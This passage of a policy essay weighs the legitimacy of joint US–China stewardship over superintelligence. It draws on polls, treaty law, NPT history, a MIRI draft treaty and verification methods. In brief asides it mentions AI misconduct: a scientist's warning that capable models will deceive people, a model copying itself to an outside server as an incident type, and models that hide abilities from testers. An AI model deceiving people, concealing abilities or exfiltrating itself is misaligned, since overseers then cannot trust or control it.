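| Brazil | 36 | 26 | 35 | 32 |
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| France | 47 | 47 | 21 | 17 |
| Japan | 41 | 43 | 41 | 7 |
| United States | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 |
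| Median of 25 | 55 | 53 | 37 | 27 |

Nigeria, Kenya, Indonesia and South Africa were the only countries where at least half of adults trusted the United States and at least half trusted China. The share who trusted both cannot exceed the lower of the two figures, so it is at most 7% in Japan and at most 24% in the median country. In Nigeria, 79% trusted each power, so at least 58% must have trusted both. Nigerians also trusted each power far more than their own country, which casts some doubt on the assumption that poorer countries would resent a duopoly.

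Some of this trust may not be well informed. Fewer than half of Kenyans had heard anything about AI. People also tend to trust countries they like. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view.

General opinion of the two powers has changed a lot since then. Pew surveyed 42,151 adults in 36 countries and territories between February and May 2026, and people viewed China more favourably than the United States in 25 of them and less favourably in only six, according to WRVO (2026). Schulman and colleagues find that in Canada favourable views of the United States fell from 57% in 2023 to 33%, while those of China rose from 14% to 44%. The 2026 report doesn't cover AI regulation, but if trust on AI still follows general opinion, America's ten-point lead over China has probably shrunk or disappeared.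 That wouldn't necessarily strengthen the case for joint stewardship, because confidence in both countries' leaders remains low in most places.

People can think a country leads in AI without trusting its models. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports a 2026 poll by the consultancy Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Clear majorities in 11 of those countries thought China was ahead of the United States in AI. When asked whose models they trusted, people put their own country's first, then Japan's, with America's just behind, while opinion on China's was divided. Japan's ranking counts against the view that the countries with the strongest AI are the natural ones for others to trust, although the poll asked about trust in products rather than regulators.

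Joint stewardship might not represent even the 21% of humanity that the United States and China govern. In *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, Li (2026) ran parallel surveys in the two countries and found that each public trusted its own government most and the rival government least. In Pew's survey, 76% of Americans had little or no trust in China to regulate AI. Joint stewardship would give the government each public trusts least a share in decisions about that public's future.

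In the Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025), a poll of 36,405 adults in 34 countries, most respondents wanted nations to work together against common threats even if it meant compromising on some national interests. Someone could support cooperation in general and still prefer a treaty among many states to a council of two.

The AI surveys also asked about each power separately, and people might trust the two differently if they acted together. Someone who trusts neither Washington nor Beijing might accept a rule that both had signed, because each would watch the other, while someone who trusts Washington might reject the same rule because Beijing had helped write it. Pollsters could ask about a joint council directly. They should also offer a wider body as an alternative, since people might prefer two stewards to none but still prefer a body in which their own country had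 a vote.

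## The objection from the equality of states

Kenyans have no vote in the United States or China, but they do have a government of their own, and in international law it has the same standing as the other two. This is the starting point for an objection to joint stewardship:

1. All states are legally equal.
2. Equal states may not bind one another without consent.
3. A duopoly over superintelligence would bind other states without their consent.
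4. A duopoly would therefore lack legitimacy.

The objection applies mainly to rules for all and exclusive possession. It doesn't apply to mutual risk reduction, in which the United States and China bind only themselves, and it has little force against open leadership as long as other states can decline without penalty. Even where the objection is strongest, equal standing alone does not show that states may be bound only by consent, since citizens are equal before the law and still have to obey statutes they voted against.

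### Equal standing and the third-state rule

Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members". Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same legal control over its territory as the United States has over its own, and the same vote in the General Assembly. The principle does not promise equal wealth or influence. Gerry Simpson's *The Great Powers, sovereign equality and the making of the United Nations* (2004) notes that sovereign equality can mean equality before the law or equality in making it. A court could apply a limit on AI training impartially to Kenya and the United States even if the United States alone had written it.

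The rule on third states, meaning states that are not party to a treaty, protects their part in making the law. Under Article 34 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a third state without its consent. For duties, Article 35 also requires that the parties intend to create the duty and that the third state expressly accept it in writing. If Washington and Beijing agreed that nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, Brazil would have no legal duty to comply, and its silence would not create one. If Brazil accepted the limit in writing, the two powers could not normally change its duty without its consent.

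*Article 34*, a legal commentary on the convention, traces the rule to the sovereignty and independence of states, but adds that it is not absolute. According to *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), when the UN's International Law Commission later drafted a parallel rule for treaties involving international organisations, its members hardly disputed the principle and argued mostly about its consequences and exceptions.

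Custom is one exception. If most states follow a treaty's rule and come to regard it as law, the rule can bind states that never signed, although on the usual view a state that objected from the start is exempt. Two states cannot create a general custom by themselves. Some treaties, such as the Antarctic Treaty, are also meant to settle a matter for everyone, and lawyers disagree about how far they succeed.

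The Security Council offers a more direct route. UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, and in 2004 the Council used this power to require every state to adopt laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. The United States and China could propose a similar resolution on AI training. It would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and Britain, France and Russia could each veto it. International law can therefore bind a reluctant Brazil, but through a procedure that Brazil accepted when it joined the United Nations and that the two powers cannot operate alone.

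### The unequal bargain of 1945

The UN Charter itself departs from the equality of states. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have permanent seats on the Security Council, and only these five of the UN's 193 members can veto its non-procedural decisions.

Simpson calls this kind of arrangement "legalised hegemony". His definition, repeated in *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux*, requires "a powerful elite of states whose superior status is recognised by minor powers". That recognition gives the elite constitutional privileges and duties, and its members treat one another as roughly equal. A US–China council might have rough equality between its members, but it would lack recognition from other states and a constitution that they had accepted.

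Smaller states recognised the permanent members' privileges without enthusiasm. Simpson quotes the German jurist Heinrich Triepel, who thought hegemony arose when a feeling of oppression gave way to "joyful subordination". There was little sign of that feeling in San Francisco, where 50 states completed the Charter between April and June 1945. Australia's foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, led the campaign against the veto. His delegation's proposal to remove it from decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. The great powers' voting formula then passed by 30 votes to 2, again with 15 abstentions.

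The smaller states gave way mainly because they feared there would otherwise be no organisation at all. The United States had never joined the League of Nations, and few delegates wanted another league without the strongest powers. Senator Tom Connally, a US delegate, tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of them to show what defeating the veto would mean. The smaller states also won concessions, including a broader right for the General Assembly to discuss world affairs and an explicit right of self-defence, which Latin American states wanted so that a veto could not stop them from defending one another.

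The veto was also less threatening than a power to command. In 1945 a decision needed seven of the Council's eleven votes, so the five permanent members could not order anyone to do anything without the votes of at least two elected members. Today they need at least four. A council of only the United States and China would not need any other state's vote.

The bargain proved hard to revise. The Charter provided for the Assembly to consider a general review conference within ten years, but none has taken place, and all five permanent members must ratify any amendment. A fixed date for widening a US–China council would achieve little without a procedure that the two countries could not block.

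Around the time of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, some liberal writers proposed a different inequality, based on how states govern. They argued that democracies should be able to use force where other states could not. *Liberal hierarchy and the licence to use force* (Reus-Smit, 2005) opposed this and defended equal rules on force. Somebody must decide which states qualify for such a licence, and the states that stand to gain are likely to be the ones deciding, so those ranked lower have little reason to accept the result.

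China could not hold a special right to use force if that right were reserved for liberal democracies, so joint stewardship would have to rest on something else, presumably capability. Capability is a weaker basis for such a right, since a democracy can at least point to how it treats its own people.

### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The closest precedent for rules written by two rivals is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it in Geneva as co-chairs of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which also included eight states outside their alliances, among them India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. Their identical drafts, dated 24 August 1967, left the inspections article blank because the two had not yet agreed on it. Over the next ten months, states without nuclear weapons obtained several changes.

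| Subject | Drafts of August 1967 | Treaty of 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful nuclear energy | A right to develop it and to take part in exchanges of information | The same right, plus a duty on states that are able to help others |
| Disarmament | An aim in the preamble | A binding duty to negotiate in good faith |
| Duration | Unlimited | 25 years, after which the parties would decide on an extension |
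| Reviews | One conference after five years | Further conferences every five years if a majority asked for them |
| Inspections | Blank | Compulsory for states without nuclear weapons |

In the negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Mexico pressed for changes on peaceful use and disarmament, Italy objected to a treaty without a time limit, and Sweden wanted regular reviews. None of these proposals removed the basic inequality between states. Under the treaty, a country counts as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which limits the category to the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China.

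On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The vote bound no state, since each government still had to sign and ratify the treaty. It entered into force in March 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it.

India abstained in the vote and has never signed. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China had tested its first bomb two years later, so by signing India would have renounced a weapon that its neighbour kept. Indian diplomats also rejected the treaty in principle, because it put strict duties on countries without nuclear weapons and few on those that had them. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and several more in 1998. Other governments responded with export controls and sanctions, but they could not accuse India of breaking a treaty it had not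 signed. In 2008 the main suppliers of nuclear technology agreed to trade with India even though it remained outside the treaty.

When the treaty's first 25 years ended in 1995, the parties extended it indefinitely without a vote. In return, states without nuclear weapons gained a stronger review process, a list of disarmament goals and a resolution on the Middle East. They gave up the option of letting the treaty lapse, which had been their best means of pressing the nuclear powers to keep their commitments.

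Many now think the nuclear powers have not kept their promise to negotiate disarmament. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, advised unanimously in 1996 that states must pursue disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The nuclear powers can fairly reply that the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to roughly 12,000. But China's arsenal has been growing. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated it at about 600 warheads in January 2025, more than double its size ten years earlier.

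The NPT shows that most states will accept a treaty that two rivals drafted, but not that they would have accepted the first draft unchanged or that they thought its inequality fair. Many countries joined partly because they did not want their neighbours to have the bomb, and they had to forgo it themselves in return. A halt to superintelligence could offer a similar bargain, since each country would gain from the others' restraint. The disarmament dispute suggests that the order of concessions matters. If other countries give up their chips first and the two powers only promise to share benefits or widen the council later, the others may have little left to bargain with.

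### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A halt that also bound the United States and China would be fairer than the NPT in one respect, because nobody would possess a superintelligence. Exclusive possession by the two powers would be less fair than the NPT, because the treaty accepted arsenals that already existed, whereas they would be creating a new division between those who had the technology and those who did not.

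The offer of peaceful use would also be harder to repeat with AI. Inspectors can check whether a country is diverting reactor fuel to weapons, but a general AI model that helps doctors may also help engineers build a stronger model. Scher and colleagues would make exceptions for new systems with specific uses, such as medicine or self-driving cars. Those exceptions would be valuable, but a country that hoped to develop its own general-purpose AI would still lose more than it would by giving up a bomb it never wanted.

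The most important difference between the NPT and a halt to superintelligence is how many countries can refuse to take part before the arrangement fails. The NPT has lasted for decades with India, Pakistan and Israel outside it, and it continued after North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A halt to superintelligence might fail if even one country refused and kept building, so its supporters need to explain why the halt should not require that country's consent.

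### Consent given later

A US–China council might begin with only its two members' consent, and other governments could well add theirs as they come to understand the danger. China and France joined the NPT only in 1992, and Brazil in 1998. But consent given in 2030 would not justify what the council did to a country over its objections in 2028. Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient who cannot be asked, but not usually on one who is awake and has said no.

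Consent also means little if a government cannot withdraw it. The MIRI draft would let a state leave on 12 months' notice, but during that time the state would have to surrender or disable all its chip clusters above the 16-H100 limit, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues say these conditions go further than those they readily found in earlier treaties. They include them because a state that left with its data centres intact could start a race. Still, staying in on those terms would be no better evidence of consent than signing under threat of sanctions.

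Joining would also commit governments to rules not yet written, because the Executive Council could amend the agreement by consensus of its own members. Other parties could attend a review conference every three years and send the Council recommendations, which it would have to consider but could reject. An amendment to the NPT, by contrast, needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state that is a party, and binds only the states that ratify it.

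Scher and colleagues want speed, but their draft already lets the head of its technical body change the training thresholds for 30 days in an emergency. A slower procedure for permanent amendments might therefore reduce safety less than it first appears to.

The agreement would also be unequal in its daily operation. A university in Brazil that wanted to train a model between the two FLOP thresholds would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and either could refuse. An American university would need the same approvals, but one would come from its own government. A surprise inspection of a suspected site would require the council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory, but Brazil could not. The two would still watch each other through their own intelligence services, which would reduce the danger of cheating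 but give Brazil no comparable protection.

Scher and colleagues model their council on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. That board has 35 members, most of them elected by the agency's member states. Following this model more closely would answer much of the objection.

### Persons rather than states

A defender of the two powers could question whether the consent of governments matters so much. States cannot suffer, and we ultimately care about what happens to people. Giving Tuvalu and India one vote each does not treat their citizens as equals, because India has far more people. A dictator who refuses a limit on AI may be protecting his own power, and his signature would be little evidence of what his people want.

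This is a good reason not to treat every government's refusal as final. It also shows that a system based on states leaves some people out. Taiwan's 23 million people have no seat at the United Nations, although a halt would depend on inspecting their chip factories. Scher and colleagues would handle this as the IAEA does. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it has declared that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors under an arrangement with the IAEA and the United States. It could accept limits on AI in the same way, though its people would then have duties under the agreement without any vote on them.

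Counting people rather than states does little to justify a duopoly, however, because most people live outside the two countries. If the two powers disregard Kenya's government in the name of Kenyans, they need to give Kenyans some other way to refuse, such as a referendum or a world assembly with real authority. Until one exists, a government is often people's only means of resisting a stronger country, even if it represents them badly.

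History also gives weaker countries reason to distrust claims to look beyond the state. In the nineteenth century, European lawyers such as James Lorimer sorted humanity into civilised, barbarous and savage peoples and denied full legal standing to those they ranked lower. Equal sovereignty gave newly independent countries a legal basis for rejecting such rankings, and they can reasonably want something better before they give it up.

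### Endangering everyone else

The point that no state has a right to put everyone else in danger is much harder to answer. If a laboratory in a country outside the agreement is about to build something that may kill people everywhere, its government cannot defend the project just by saying it never signed. Part of this principle is already in international law. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships in the Corfu Channel and killed more than 40 sailors. The ICJ held in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. A state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used in ways that violate other states' rights, and it has this duty even if it has not signed a treaty about mines.

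The same judgment also limits the argument. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the channel for mines against Albania's wishes, and the court held that this violated Albanian sovereignty. Albania's wrong had not given Britain a right to police Albanian waters. The British were mainly gathering evidence, so the case does not settle what they could have done if another ship had been about to hit a mine. But it separates three things that supporters of enforcement tend to combine: a duty not to endanger others, a right to decide exactly what that duty requires, and a right to impose it by force.

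The United States and China owe the same duty, so neither could invoke it against Brazil while continuing its own project.

### Pressure, sabotage and force

The milder measures in the MIRI draft raise few problems of consent. A government may generally refuse to sell chips to another country or issue visas to its citizens, though trade agreements can limit this. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the ICJ held that an American trade embargo did not breach the customary rule against intervention, although it did break a treaty between the two countries. Economic pressure to sign an agreement does not normally make the signature invalid, though an unlawful threat of force does under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention.

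Article XII of the MIRI draft would authorise "Protective Actions" against a state inside or outside the agreement on credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence or was about to start. These could include sabotage and military action, such as cyberattacks, seizure of chips and strikes on data centres. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and argue that the speed and scale of the threat may require a state to act first.

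It is difficult to read the United Nations Charter as allowing one state to use force to stop another from training an AI system. The Charter forbids members to use force against another state's territory or independence, and Article 51 preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers would allow a state to strike first when an attack is about to begin, but training an AI system is not obviously an attack, and the government responsible may not intend to harm anyone. In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor and claimed self-defence. The Security Council, including the United States and China, voted unanimously to condemn the raid.

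Scher and colleagues cite other precedents, including the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These show that powerful states sometimes use force to stop a dangerous technology, but not that the force they used was lawful. The UN sanctions on North Korea, which the draft also cites, came from the Security Council, whose authority North Korea had accepted in the Charter. Simpson suggests that strongly preventive versions of pre-emptive self-defence, which few states accept, might be seen as an attempt to extend legalised hegemony.

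The draft tries to deal with retaliation by having the parties agree that a proper Protective Action is not aggression. Under the third-state rule, that agreement cannot bind a target that never joined, so the target would keep all its rights under the UN Charter, including a right to defend itself. Charter obligations also prevail over those in any other treaty.

A plea of necessity might fit the case better. It can excuse a state that breaks a rule because nothing else will avert a grave and imminent danger. But in the International Law Commission's version, it cannot excuse aggression, and a state that helped create the danger cannot invoke it. The second condition would be a problem for the United States and China, because their companies developed the technology.

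The law could be wrong about an emergency it was not written for. Suppose a laboratory outside the agreement will begin a training run tomorrow that has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Its government has rejected every appeal, and a cyber operation could stop the run without hurting anybody. It is hard to believe that other countries should respect that country's sovereignty and wait. But the same reasoning would allow Brazil to stop the run if it had the means, and would apply equally to a laboratory in California or Shenzhen. Article XII reflects this by authorising any party to act. Anyone might have this right of defence, so it gives the United States and China no special authority to write rules for the rest of the world.

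Real cases would seldom be so clear. Article XII could cover a research programme that was still years from a working system, and the evidence would probably be weakest where force was most likely. Scher and colleagues explain that watching a data centre from outside gives only some clues about what its chips are doing, and that assurance requires inspectors or monitoring equipment inside. A state that has refused to join will usually have neither. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove stocks of banned weapons that turned out not to exist, and chemical shells are easier for inspectors to identify than a banned AI programme would be.

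The draft contains some sensible restraints. Except in emergencies, force would come only after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and it could not use the action to take territory or change a government. The Executive Council would then review whether the action had been necessary and proportionate, but if the United States or China had carried it out, the attacker would be one of the two judges.

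Buchanan and Keohane proposed a stricter system in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). A state that wanted to use preventive force would present its evidence to the Security Council beforehand and accept an impartial investigation afterwards, with penalties if its claims proved false. If a veto blocked the Council, the state could turn to a coalition of democracies, which again raises the question of who qualifies. The investigation would still clearly improve on Article XII, which provides neither an outside judge nor compensation for a country attacked by mistake.

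Enforcement would also fall unequally on the states outside the agreement. The two powers might bomb a data centre in a weak country but would be very unlikely to bomb one in Russia or India, which have nuclear weapons. This inequality wouldn't make it wrong to stop the weak country if the danger were real, but it would give every government that feared a strike another reason to want nuclear weapons.

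Whether the pressure is justified depends largely on whether it is meant to stop dangerous work or to make a state accept the council. A country might refuse to join but keep its training runs below the ceiling and let inspectors it trusted confirm this. It would then be no more dangerous than a member. Continuing to deny it chips would only punish it for rejecting the authority of Washington and Beijing, and the danger of superintelligence could not justify that.

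## The objection from distrust between the two powers

The United States and China could enforce limits on other countries only while they agreed with each other, yet Washington has tried harder to keep advanced chips from China than from any other country. Joint stewardship raises two opposite worries: that the two countries will fall out before the job is done (breakdown), and that they will cooperate too closely and run the technology for themselves at everyone else's expense (collusion).

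Distrust between the United States and China is direct evidence for the worry that joint stewardship would break down. It also partly answers the worry that the two governments would collude, because governments that suspect each other find it harder to conspire. But rivals can still make deals at other people's expense. In 1907 Britain and Russia, which had competed in Central Asia for most of a century, divided Persia into a Russian zone in the north, a British zone in the south-east and a neutral zone between them, without consulting the Persian government. Distrust partly motivated the deal, since each wanted to keep the other away from the territory it cared about most. A US–China duopoly could likewise harm others while it lasted, even if it was unstable.

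### What each side wanted from the talks

The American and Chinese governments seem to have wanted different things from their first official dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the American side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who hoped to get export controls lifted. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) describes the meeting more favorably, as a cautious but meaningful step that covered AI risks, global governance and matters of mutual concern. Both accounts could be right, since Sun describes the agenda and Singer the motives. But no second official AI dialogue followed for more than two years, which *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual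 Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls remarkable given how fast the technology was moving.

Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the United States should again refuse to trade "chips for safety" by loosening export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. He wants the two sides to discuss only extreme risks, starting with how to test models for them. He is more hopeful about new talks than he was about those in 2024 because Chinese researchers now take these risks more seriously. The Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has built its own tests for them, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled Anthropic's.

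If the United States won't offer chips, China will restrain itself only out of its own fear of the technology. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects evidence of that fear. Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. MIRI wants a treaty and chose its examples accordingly, and neither scientist decides what the Chinese government does. Still, some of the government's advisers evidently share the concern that brought American experts to Geneva.

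Some Americans also value the talks as a source of intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, as saying that dialogue gives Washington "visibility into where China is going" with AI. She asked whether the United States wanted to lose its chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. This argument may help persuade sceptics in Washington to keep talking, but it would also give a Chinese official who read it good reason to say less.

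### Chips and copied models

On 16 November 2026, as Trump set off to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, converted from the department's own unit as reported in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule can also cover chips already installed if their owner starts using them for Chinese customers. It took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

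Deutschlandfunk's *Skandal um Nvidia* (2026) reported that Beijing called the rule coercion and interference. The timing may have had as much to do with American politics as with China. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes a department scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips. But a partner that tightens controls to satisfy domestic critics is only slightly more reassuring than one that does so out of hostility.

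The two sides also distrust each other over distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had broken its terms of service by training on its models' answers, and Anthropic made similar accusations against three Chinese companies in February 2026. Asia Times (2026) reported that protecting intellectual property was due to be near the top of the agenda at the September summit. In June, the Communist Party's newspaper accused American companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry (People's Daily Online, 2026). Such disputes are hard to settle because the questions a distiller sends to a model can look like an ordinary customer's.

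American officials are open about wanting to win. Seth (2026) reports that Bessent said in June that the biggest risk to America on AI was China getting ahead. In his New York speech in November, he said the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times. The paper also reported an interview after Shenzhen in which he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using. In the same interview, he promised curbs on remote access to chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support. He told a panel quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

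Cold War history suggests that McGuire's ceiling could be higher than it looks. From about 1949 the United States and its allies blocked exports of a long list of advanced goods to the Soviet Union. The embargo was still in place in 1987, when the two superpowers agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Export controls therefore do not rule out a serious agreement. But missiles are easier to count than AI research is to monitor, and that agreement came after decades of negotiation.

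The rivalry also affects third states directly. Under the November rule, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates need American licences for advanced chips, with some exceptions. But the competition also gives other countries a choice of partners. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the global South, around its July conference in Shanghai. If the two powers settled their differences and ran AI together, such countries might no longer be able to turn to one when the other offered poor terms.

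### A common language for risk

In an article of 28 September, Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations proposed a starting point that requires very little trust. The two governments would first agree on what counts as dangerous autonomy in a model, when a model's behaviour is a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI*, a Vietnamese report on the proposal, explains that Liu thinks AI changes too quickly for a fixed line between safe and unsafe. He prefers a system that tracks risks as they change and sets a level of response for each. Neither country would have to share its core technology or adopt the other's policies, and the arrangement should keep working even if competition gets worse.

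The idea is practical because the new incident channel will be of little use until both sides agree on what to report. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted by VOA, says each government must make its own companies report serious incidents before the two can set a threshold for telling each other. Scholars have already done some of the groundwork. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019, and each side has published three reports on AI terms, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

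Definitions can still favour one side. Liu complains that most advanced American models are closed to outsiders, and wants American companies to disclose more about their risks. The request is reasonable, but his institute has links to China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, so American companies will wonder who would read what they disclose. Nor can either government use shared terms to tell whether the other is being honest. Both might agree that a model copying itself to an outside server counts as an incident, and one might still hide it when it happens.

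### When restraint makes sense

A simple game shows how much the two countries would need to trust each other to show restraint. Suppose each country either limits its development of superintelligence or races to build it, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and the American result comes first in each cell.

| | China restrains | China races |
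|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose each country gets 4 if both restrain, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it restrains alone. Let *p* be the probability American officials assign to China restraining. For the United States, restraint then has an expected value of 4*p*, and racing has an expected value of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is better only if *p* is above two thirds. If American officials put the chance at 60%, they expect 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so they race even though they think China will probably restrain. Chinese officials who reason the same way will race too, and both countries will get 2 instead of 4 even though neither wanted to dominate the other.

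Suppose inspectors can detect secret racing fairly early. The cheater gains less, say 2 instead of 3, and the betrayed country has time to recover some ground, so it gets 1 instead of 0. Restraint is now worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, while racing is worth 2 whatever the other side does. The value of *p* above which restraint is the better choice therefore falls to one third. Washington could have good reason to restrain itself even if it thought China would probably cheat.

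Trust does not help if racing alone is worth 5 and the other payoffs are as in the table. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint for any probability *p*. Even a government certain of its rival's restraint would do better by racing. Inspections would have to reduce the expected gain from racing alone. Suppose they catch a cheat with probability *q*, early enough that both countries go back to racing and get 2 each. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth 5 − 3*q* on average, and the betrayed side gets 2*q*. Restraint cannot be the better choice unless *q* is above one third. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the probability of the rival's restraint must again exceed two thirds. If they catch 80%, it must exceed about 22%.

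Repeated dealings can also make restraint worthwhile. With a prize of 5, a cheat gains 1 today but loses 2 in every later round if the other side stops cooperating for good. If the chance of another round is always above one third, the expected loss is greater than the gain. This is one reason trading partners who dislike each other often keep their promises. But whichever country first built a superintelligence might never need the other's cooperation again, in which case the threat of losing it would not deter cheating.

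Much therefore depends on what each government thinks it would win. Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins" suggests a prize well above 4, at least if he meant superintelligence rather than AI in general. Scher and colleagues expect the winner to lose control of what it has built, which would make racing alone far worse than mutual restraint. A government that agreed with them would need much less trust in its rival, so better evidence about the danger might do more to encourage restraint than better relations would. The game also leaves out companies, which may race against their own government's wishes, and it gives each government only two choices. Real governments can begin with small steps that would do them little harm if the other side cheated.

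### What inspectors can and cannot find out

Verification works best on things that are large, physical and hard to make. Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips and compare its electricity use with the work its owner declares. This gives them an upper limit on how much training the chips could have done. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check a particular training run. Chips would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later produce a record of the run, and inspectors would repeat short sections of it to see if the results matched the fingerprints. If 1% of the sections were false and inspectors repeated 300 chosen at random, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false section.

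These methods do not account for chips that inspectors do not know exist. A training run of 10^26 FLOP could be completed in three months with 25,000 chips, and the gap between Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of the chips smuggled into China is more than fifty times that number. Inspectors would need a credible count before a limit on training meant much, and Chinese companies would have to admit to chips they were never supposed to have.

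Inspectors would also struggle to find a better algorithm on a researcher's laptop, or a stolen copy of a model on a few ordinary servers. They cannot be sure that a model that passes their tests has no hidden abilities, and they cannot establish what a government will do next year.

A mutual halt on large training runs is easier to check than an arrangement in which only the two powers may have superintelligence, because a single large run is enough to prove a breach of the halt. Under exclusive possession, each power needs to know what the other is using its superintelligence for, and a data centre used to design medicines may look much like one used to plan a cyberattack. Distrust is therefore a bigger problem for exclusive possession, although that arrangement would give the two powers the most.

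Good inspections will also produce false alarms. If 1% of inspections wrongly suggest cheating, 200 inspections a year have an 87% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a standing commission in 1972 where they could raise suspected violations in private before either side acted on them. An AI agreement would need something similar, along with a way to protect what inspectors learned. Triolo similarly thinks the incident channel will last through periods of tension only if both sides can keep sensitive information safe.

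### A bargain before the race is decided

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought consider what governments should do before AI starts to speed up its own development. They suggest that the United States and China could agree, while neither knows who will win, to respect each other and share the gains, just as two people who each hold half the tickets in a lottery might agree before the draw to split the prize.

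Suppose the winner would take gains worth 100 and the loser nothing. Each extra unit is worth less to a country than the one before, so we can use the square root of its share as a rough measure of value. With even odds, the gamble is worth half of √100, or 5, to each side. A guaranteed share of 25 is worth as much as the gamble, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 25. If the United States has a 90% chance of winning, the gamble is worth 9 to it and 1 to China. Washington will then insist on at least 81, and Beijing should accept anything above 1. A bargain is still possible, but its terms get worse for the weaker side as the outcome becomes easier to predict.

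The uncertainty over who will win may already be too small to support an equal split. Bessent said in May that the United States could have "wholesome discussions" with China on AI "because we are in the lead", and doubted that it would be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He seems to think the lead makes talks safe for America, not that America should insure against losing it. The bargain also fails if each government mainly wants to be ahead of the other, because any split that helps one then hurts the other.

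Even a fair bargain would be hard to enforce. Once one side had a superintelligence, there might be no way to make that side give the other its share. The two countries would need to build sharing into the project from the start, for example by splitting control of the chips so that neither could run the system alone. That would require far more openness than either has shown.

Third states have a different problem with this bargain. The United States and China can each give up a chance of winning in return for a share. Kenya knows it will not win, so it has no such chance to trade. The philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their place in society. American and Chinese negotiators would know which country they represented, so their uncertainty about who will win gives them no reason to look after Kenyans.

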